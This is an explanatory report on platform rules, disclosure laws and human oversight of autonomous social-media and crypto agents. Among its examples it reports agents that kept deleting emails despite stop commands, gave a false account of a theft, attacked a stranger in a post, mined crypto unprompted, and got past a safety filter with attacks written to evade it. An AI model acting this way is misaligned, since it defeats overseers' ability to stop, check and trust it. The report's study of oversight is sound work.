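The main social media platforms let AI agents post as long as they follow rules on labelling, spam and deception. X, Reddit, Meta and Bluesky have no general requirement that a person read an agent's posts before they appear. Laws in California, the European Union and China are also mostly about disclosing that a machine wrote the text. An operator can comply with them without disclosing that it owns the token its agent recommends.

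### X's rules for automated accounts

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, hold account owners responsible for what their software does. An agent may post for information, entertainment or novelty. It may reply only to people who have shown they want to hear from it, for instance by replying to one of its posts, and only once per interaction. If AI writes the replies, the operator needs X's written approval in advance.

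X also tells developers to switch on an "Automated" label, name the operator in the account's bio and link the bot to an account that a person manages. It bans automated likes without exception. Since 9 October 2026, according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users have been explicitly responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions" on their behalf.

An operator who installed Eliza and kept its default settings could easily break these rules. The newer connector page lists automatic likes and automatic replies to mentions as on by default, and the replies need X's approval. The posting code puts trending topics into the prompt, although X forbids automated posts about them. Some operators gave Eliza their account's login details instead of using the official API, and X now threatens permanent suspension for automation outside the API.

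X enforces part of the policy through its software. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that since February 2026, a bot can reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the bot. X also charges 1.5 cents for each post made through the API, or 20 cents if the post contains a link. An Eliza agent's operator would pay about $7 a month for 16 scheduled posts a day without links, compared with $200 a month for basic access in mid-2025. Someone sending 10,000 links a day would pay $2,000 a day. These prices discourage bulk advertising but not a single agent that praises its operator's token a few times a day.

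### How a platform detects an agent

A platform knows that a post sent through its API came from a program. If a program uses the ordinary website instead, the platform has to infer this from how the account behaves.

When X suspects that an account is a bot, it asks the user for a selfie video or a fingerprint or face scan on their phone, as Hutchinson reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). X plans to add a simpler test in which the user waves at the camera. These checks can show that a person is available, but not who writes the posts. An operator could pass one in a few seconds and then let the agent keep posting.

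Even an accurate detector will flag many real people, because most accounts are not bots. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a detector flags 99% of bots and 1% of people. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would flag 495 bots and 95 people, so about one in six flagged accounts would belong to a person. *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that X's crackdown was increasingly catching genuine users.

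A platform can hide an account's posts from search, suspend the account or cut off its API access. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". X then posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours, according to Montti's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026). A month later X identified a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

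X's rules are less strict than Bier's statement, which sounds like a ban on agents that post without prior review. In August 2026, X even began offering businesses a way to build their own automated response agents, as Hutchinson describes in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (2026). X explains that bots created through its own system have no password and display an "Automated by" label that names the owner's account. The label makes the operator much easier to find than a voluntary note in a bio would.

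### Reddit, Meta and Bluesky

Reddit has gone further than X in making operators register. Since 31 March 2026 it has put an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. It may ask a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it, and it prefers outside verification services that don't reveal the user's name to Reddit. It removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before users see them. In a later, undated clarification, Reddit says that AI agents are among the "apps" that must register. An operator may post from one labelled automated account, but may not use scripts or AI to create dozens.

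Reddit largely lets its communities set their own rules on AI-written text. Under the newer sitewide rules, though, the University of Zurich's secret accounts on r/changemyview would probably have needed labels, which would have ruined the experiment.

Reddit is also closing its public data API. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that unregistered bots lose access on 12 January 2027 and everyone else in March. All trusted automation will eventually run on Reddit's own developer platform, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit can then switch off a misbehaving agent more easily, but volunteer moderators who wrote their own tools will have to move them to the platform too.

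Meta's 2024 labelling policy requires users to disclose realistic AI-made video and audio, but not text. For text posts, Meta relies on its rules against spam, fake accounts and coordinated deception, which it used against the Iranian and Israeli networks in 2026. A single agent that openly posts under its own name could comply with all of these rules.

Bluesky's *Community Guidelines*, dated September 2025, have no specific rule on AI agents. They ban spam, accounts that deceive people about who is behind them, and commercial posts that aren't disclosed as commercial. Bluesky separately tells developers that automated interactions count as spam if they send people notifications. Since March 2026, an agent's operator has been able to add a "bot" label, and *Build an Agent*, an AT Protocol guide for the network Bluesky runs on, supplies the code for adding it.

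That label is voluntary. The pseudonymous blogger astral100 reports that a Bluesky user asked three unlabelled bots to add it. One complied within hours, another kept posting about 142 replies a day without a label, and the third kept using an invented persona with over 5,000 followers. Three accounts are too few to estimate how many operators comply, but existing bans on spam and deception could have covered both refusals, so the problem may have been a lack of enforcement.

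### Eliza Labs against X

X controls who may automate an account, and in June 2025 it suspended the accounts of Shaw Walters and Eliza Labs, the company behind Eliza. They sued on 27 August, arguing that X had broken antitrust law, which restricts how a dominant company may treat its competitors.

Eliza Labs' antitrust complaint alleged that X exploited its technology, suspended its account and then launched competing products, according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s X Corp Hit With Antitrust Lawsuit From Startup Eliza Labs* (2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs' litigation over alleged monopolistic conduct regarding AI agents software* reports that Eliza Labs also claimed the suspension was meant to pressure it into buying an "exorbitantly expensive" developer's licence that it didn't need.

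In Eliza Labs' lawsuit against X, the only issue a court is known to have decided was where to hold the case, and X won. Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025) records that a California federal court sent the case to Texas in October because Eliza Labs had agreed to X's terms on the choice of court. The two companies then agreed to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*. In December the Texas court dismissed the suit with prejudice, so Eliza Labs can't bring the same claims again.

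Eliza Labs itself requested the dismissal reported in MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). The court did not decide whether X had treated a competitor unfairly or whether Eliza's agents had broken X's rules. Developers therefore still don't know how far a platform can restrict other companies' agents while selling its own.

### Disclosure laws in December 2026

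| Law or position | Who has the duty | Is an unpaid hobbyist covered? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since July 2019 | The person using the bot | Yes, if they deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, since August 2026 | The system's provider and its deployer | Not as a deployer acting for purely personal reasons, but possibly as a provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover |
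| China's labelling measures, since September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who publish AI content | Yes | Depends on other laws |
| The SEC staff's statement on memecoins, February 2025 | Nobody, as it creates no duty | Not applicable | None, though fraud laws still apply |

California's law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of its messages in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law doesn't hold operators liable if they disclose that the account is a bot, and it imposes no duties on platforms.

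The requirement of intent is a serious weakness when agents post without review, because an operator who never read a deceptive post can deny having meant to deceive anyone. Assembly Bill 410, introduced in 2025, proposed making bots identify themselves regardless of intent. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil suits who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, such as negligence.

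Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of intent. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it into service, and the deployer, who uses it. If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it to make clear to them that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. When deployers publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest, they must disclose that an AI wrote it.

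This last duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. An operator may therefore leave out the notice if they approve each post about a public issue, but not if they let the agent publish by itself.

The EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August as planned. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Open-source systems aren't exempt from Article 50. A hobbyist who uses an agent for fun isn't a deployer under the Act, but one who builds an agent and releases it under their own name might be a provider, even if it's free.

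China's labeling measures apply to AI services, platforms and users. Services must add a visible label to generated text and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms check for these labels and tag posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users who publish AI-generated material must declare it, even if they are unpaid. The system works best when Chinese regulators can enforce the rules on the service, the platform and the user. An agent that runs a Chinese open model on a computer abroad and posts to X is largely outside the system.

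### Are memecoins securities?

In February 2025, SEC staff stated that typical memecoins are not securities. Creators therefore don't have to register them with the SEC, and buyers don't get the protection of federal securities law. The statement is the staff's view and doesn't bind the courts. It also doesn't cover products that are called memecoins just to avoid regulation.

An agent's token could still come under securities law. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 test, an investment contract exists if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. An operator who sells tokens by promising to raise their price by improving the agent comes closer to meeting this test than one who sells them as a joke. The ai16z holders' lawsuit made no securities claims, so it did not address whether securities law applies.

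For an agent that praises its operator's coin, the rules on paid promotion matter most. US securities law requires promoters to disclose when an issuer is paying them to praise a security. That rule doesn't apply if the token isn't a security, but general fraud law still does, and the CFTC can act against fraud and manipulation involving commodities. In 2021 the CFTC sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee for recommending digital tokens on Twitter after secretly buying them. That case depended on evidence about what a person knew and planned.

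### One agent, several countries

Suppose the operator of the FERN agent lives in Paraguay and runs it with an open model on a home computer. The agent posts on X in English, and its followers include people in California and Germany. It calls FERN its favourite coin without mentioning that the operator created the token and holds 200,000 units. A hundred followers buy, the operator sells, and the followers together lose 40.5 SOL.

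X can suspend an unlabeled account or one whose agent replies without approval. It can't return the money or stop the model from running, and the operator may open another account. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects X from most civil claims over its users' posts.

**California's bot law** might apply if the operator hid that the account was a bot. But the law covers sales of "goods or services", and it isn't clear that a memecoin is either. The operator could also comply by writing "bot" in the account's bio. Followers would then know that a program had written the recommendation, but not that its operator was about to sell.

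**US fraud law** is a better fit. It applies even if the operator lives abroad, as long as they deliberately deceived American buyers. Prosecutors or the CFTC would have to identify the person behind the wallet, prove the deception and get help from Paraguay. "My favourite coin" is also a vague opinion, so the case would depend largely on whether hiding the planned sale made that statement misleading. The followers could sue, but they lost an average of about 0.4 SOL each, too little to pay for a lawyer in another country.

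**The EU's AI Act** can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. An operator whose agent promotes a token for profit would probably have to disclose that followers were dealing with an AI, because that use is hard to describe as purely personal. The Act has no rule about disclosing the tokens.

The EU's regulation on crypto markets, known as MiCA, treats people as manipulating the market if they voice an opinion about a crypto asset they already hold and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The FERN scheme fits this description almost exactly. National authorities must be able to fine individuals at least €5 million for the worst cases. However, the rule covers only assets that are admitted to a trading platform or for which someone has requested admission, so it probably doesn't apply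 if FERN trades only in an automated pool that nobody operates as a platform.

In this example, only the operator is clearly exposed to liability. The model's developer released a file and has no control over the agent. The developers of the agent software are in much the same position, unless they promoted the scheme or knowingly helped with it.

The largest gap is in disclosure, and it would remain even if every authority could find the operator. Suppose the account carries a bot label, the operator has X's approval, and the agent posts only sincere-sounding opinions about a token that trades in a single pool. No disclosure rule described here clearly requires the operator to tell followers about the 200,000 FERN. A victim or prosecutor would have to prove fraud after the sale.

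### The case against new rules

Opponents of stricter rules argue first from free speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, under which the state had fined a woman for distributing unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A person who publishes through an agent is still publishing, and may have good reasons for remaining anonymous. A dissident, for example, might use an agent to disguise a recognisable writing style.

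Requiring labels on bots can also affect people who don't use bots. When California was drafting its bot law in 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a provision that would have made platforms investigate and remove suspected bots. People falsely reported as bots might have had to prove they were human, perhaps by revealing their identity. Legislators removed the provision. X now asks users it suspects of being bots for similar proof, and a whistleblower may be reluctant to send a selfie video.

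Another objection is that new duties would burden honest hobbyists while fraudsters ignored them. The two Bluesky bots that refused a label might not obey a law either, particularly if their operators lived abroad. Fraud is already illegal, and prosecutors might achieve more by tracing a few large schemes than by enforcing rules about account bios. Strict access rules could also strengthen the platforms, which can approve their own agents and exclude competitors, as Eliza Labs accused X of doing.

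These objections are strong against making every account prove that a person runs it, but much weaker against a narrow duty to disclose token holdings when an agent promotes the token. An operator could write "the operator of this account owns FERN" without giving a name, and US courts generally allow more regulation of commercial advertising than of political speech. A dishonest operator could still omit the disclosure, but a prosecutor would then only need to prove the holding and the omission, not what the operator meant by a post they hadn't read.

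## How can people oversee an agent that acts before anyone reviews it?

An agent that posts every two minutes makes 720 posts a day. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each post would need four hours to read them all. Reviewing the posts of a thousand such agents would take 4,000 hours a day, or 500 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

Reading a sample takes fewer staff but misses most harmful posts. Suppose one post in 1,000 is harmful and staff read a random 5%. The thousand agents write 720,000 posts a day, 720 of them harmful. Twenty-five people can read the 36,000 posts in the sample, which would include about 36 harmful ones. The other 684 would go unread. The sample still gives the operator a decent estimate of how often the agents write harmful posts, and a jump from 36 to 100 in one day would be a clear warning. But it does very little to protect the people whom the unread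 posts attack or mislead.

### Approving by habit

These figures optimistically assume that readers notice every harmful post they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

The best measurement of how well people review an agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That proves little by itself, because most commands are safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests,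 though the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check in its own product. A post is also easier to understand than a command. But an agent that posts every two minutes reaches its fiftieth post in under two hours.

People also approve things they shouldn't when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since they had only 18 requests to review. One likely reason is that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside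 it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a hired reader who sees "FERN is my favourite coin" can't tell from the text that the operator is about to sell.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that training a model on such approvals will teach it to produce whatever tired people accept. They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill to judge it. Their evidence comes from existing research, and the long-term loss of skill is less certain than the short-term loss of attention.

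Their most useful remedy is to plant known errors in the review queue. If an operator adds 20 bad drafts to a week's queue and the reviewer stops 12, the reviewer probably misses about 40% of similar real drafts too. They also recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them, and excluding anyone who benefits from approval. That last rule would disqualify an operator who holds the token the agent is promoting.

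According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Approval only for costly or irreversible acts

An operator can save a reviewer's attention for the decisions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats that attention as limited, and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and approves a malicious action near the end. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of reviewers, but Claude Code's users do behave as it would predict. They reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval but only 3% of requests to take a single action, though some of those rejections must have been unrelated to safety.

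Companies already vary how much approval they require in this way. Amazon's agent platform can prompt a person to confirm an action or hand it over for them to edit. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code work unattended on all his programming but reads its reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

Grading works well when few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a public post is similarly irreversible. If a posting agent needed approval for every irreversible action, its operator would again have to read 720 posts a day.

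The operator could instead require approval only for posts that name a private person, ask for money or mention a token. A rule about named people would have held MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh for approval, while a post about fog and seagulls could go out without review.

People may not write rules that strict. Yan asked another group of participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on each action individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rules did worse. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a time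 when the person may be in a hurry.

Grading each action separately also misses harm that builds up from harmless parts, as with the iLands emails to Jeff Sebo.

### Spending and posting limits

A spending limit in the harness works even when nobody is watching. The most an agent can lose is its daily cap times the number of days until someone notices, so a $20 cap with a weekly check limits the loss to $140. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip. A cap of $200 per payment would have stopped this if the code calculated the tokens' value correctly. Keeping only a few hundred dollars in the wallet would have limited the loss to that amount even if the code got the value wrong.

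Posting limits reduce both the harm an agent can do and the amount its operator has to read. At 16 posts a day, the upper end of Eliza's default schedule, an operator can read everything in about five minutes. If the agent turns abusive right after a daily check, it can publish 16 bad posts before the next check instead of 720. But a limit doesn't filter out bad posts, and a single post can do harm, as the attack on Shambaugh did.

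### When an agent holds crypto

Marino and Juels argue that crypto creates three new kinds of risk when agents can use it:

- **Autonomy:** there may be no institution with the power to stop the agent's transactions or undo them.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may not be able to tell which agent controls an address, or whether an agent controls it at all.
- **Automaticity:** a smart contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so strangers can safely work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

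In one paper's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings by any means, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can keep taking people's money after the operator switches the agent off.

Marino and Juels want researchers to test agents for such behaviour before release and to develop protections such as spending caps, wallets that also need a person's signature, reversible transactions and kill switches inside contracts. They don't propose a ban. They accept that crypto is easier to control than its reputation suggests. Exchanges often identify customers who convert it into ordinary money, and some issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze the tokens they issue. A cautious operator could keep an agent's funds in a stablecoin that can be frozen.

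The cases so far support the point about irreversible payments better than the rest. Marino and Juels cite the aixbt theft, but the intruder used the operator's control panel. They also cite Truth Terminal, but Andy Ayrey controlled its wallet. Their closest example of an agent pursuing money unprompted is one that Alibaba researchers were developing, which began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

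### Delayed publication

The harness can delay each post to give someone a chance to object. If the delay is 30 minutes, an agent that posts every two minutes will have about 15 posts waiting at any time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing reviewers related actions as a batch, and a person who sees 15 posts together may notice that 11 of them mention the same token. But the harness publishes each post unless someone objects, so the delay doesn't help while the operator is asleep.

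A blog post can usually wait a day for review, but a reply to a joke has to go out quickly. Pausing for review is most useful for payments, because nobody can refund them after they are signed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes "rollbacks", which are built-in ways to undo what an agent has done. These would work better for a company's internal records than for a public post that people have already read.

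### A second model as filter

A second language model can check every post without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did equally well late in a session. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 89.6%.

If a filter did as well on the thousand agents' posts, it would stop about 641 of the 720 harmful ones each day. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless posts by mistake, staff would have about 7,800 flagged posts to read each day. Reading them would take six people instead of 500, and about one in twelve would be harmful instead of one in a thousand.

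Posts are probably harder to judge than commands, because a false accusation can look just like a true one, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* also notes that agents tend to try another route after a refusal. If each rewording of a harmful post had an independent 11% chance of passing, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of ten attempts got through. Claude Code limits such retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

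Deliberate attacks are more likely than ordinary mistakes to get past a filter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks specifically to get past Claude Code's filter. At first 12% succeeded, and 7% still did after Anthropic strengthened the filter.

A filter also blocks only what its owner wants blocked, and the operator of the FERN agent would have no reason to block praise for FERN.

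### Logs

Logs record what an agent did, but they don't stop it. They are also long and technical. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's own summary may not match its actions, and they suggest checking such summaries against the raw logs. The aixbt account's false explanation of its own theft shows why this check is necessary.

Automatic alerts make logs more useful. Anthropic could have learned of the false police tip in Philadelphia much sooner if it had received an alert for every form submitted to an outside website. Logs are less useful to outsiders because the operator usually holds them and can withhold or edit them.

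### Who can switch an agent off?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to ask before acting. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the software lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation to save space. The agent then started deleting emails and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and in a post that Willison quotes, she wrote that she had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

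Her instruction and her commands to stop were both just text for the model to read. An effective off switch ends the program or cancels its keys, whatever the model does. The operator of a posting agent should be able to do this from a phone.

If the operator doesn't act, the platform can. It can suspend a single account, but it may need to stop many agents at once, such as when a malicious message is spreading from one to the next. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a platform could close without affecting people. Closing them would not stop an agent that uses the ordinary website as a person does.

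Somebody also has to decide to use the switch, which MJ Rathbun's operator didn't do for six days. Claude Code's users seem to be more alert. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They were waiting for the work, which gave them a reason to watch that an operator whose agent posts all night doesn't have.

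### Tying an agent to a responsible person

People harmed by an agent need to know who can switch it off. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) later developed the idea in more detail. Each running copy of an AI system would have its own ID, like the tail number on an aircraft. The ID could also carry information such as who runs the system and what incidents it has caused. A payment service could slow down, but not block, agents without an ID, which would give operators a reason to get one.

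Such an ID has to be hard to fake. A digital signature can prove who issued it, but the recipient also needs proof that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Otherwise, a fraudster could copy a trusted agent's ID and use it.

In their 2025 paper, which Seth Lazar co-wrote, Chan and colleagues add "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. They compare this to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and release it only for a good reason, such as a court case. With a system like this, Shambaugh could have complained to MJ Rathbun's operator on the first day without learning who it was. However, the register of names could leak.

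Operators with more to hide are less likely to sign up. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, creators will prefer the AI's actions to be hard to trace. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research that found websites with a particular privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

China has gone furthest towards a national system for registering agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which people verify their identity once and then register each agent separately, without revealing their names to the platforms. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and took public comments on agent identity until April. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded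 that it was too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

Finding the operator doesn't settle who is to blame. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the developers of an agent's framework or the company behind its model might share responsibility with the owner.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They divide autonomy into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes new code. From a review of research and products, they conclude that risks to safety,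 security and privacy grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to make up for these risks.

They acknowledge that some researchers see full autonomy as a way to understand human intelligence, or as part of building AI that could help with problems like climate change, but they argue that people should keep some control even over such systems. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported over 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

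That example supports human control under good conditions. The officers had one alarm to investigate and independent instruments to check it against, while someone reading an agent's six-hundredth post of the day has neither. In a 2026 paper with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh largely concede this, arguing that most current oversight doesn't work.

Their definition also leaves out many of the agents that caused concern, because the scale measures what the model controls, not whether anyone is checking. An Eliza agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions isn't fully autonomous on this scale, even if it posts 720 times a day and nobody reads the posts. An OpenClaw agent that writes and runs its own commands comes much closer.

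Others would give an agent more freedom when the risk is lower. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The company profits when people let its agents run for longer, but its figures on inattentive reviewers support the argument. Mitchell and colleagues disagree with this less than their title suggests, because they also favour partly autonomous agents whose freedom depends on the task. It is harder to decide whose risk counts, since the operator usually sets the limits and risks almost nothing when an agent publishes a blog post attacking a stranger.

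Some builders see independence as the main purpose of their agents. In February 2026 a developer who posts as Sigil described a future "Web4" of agents with their own wallets. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* summarises the vision as systems that persist without depending on any single operator. Some builders have tried to lock themselves out of their agents' accounts. People usually run such agents to earn money, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026).

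Truth Terminal's followers had to trust that Ayrey wouldn't sell the agent's tokens or write its posts himself. Followers of an agent that no one controlled wouldn't need to trust an operator, but they would also have nobody to ask for a correction.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told Sigil that the idea was wrong. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, and wrote that for now the result is "slop instead of solving useful problems for people". If an agent without an operator publishes a false accusation, only the platform may be able to remove it, and the agent can still post it somewhere else.
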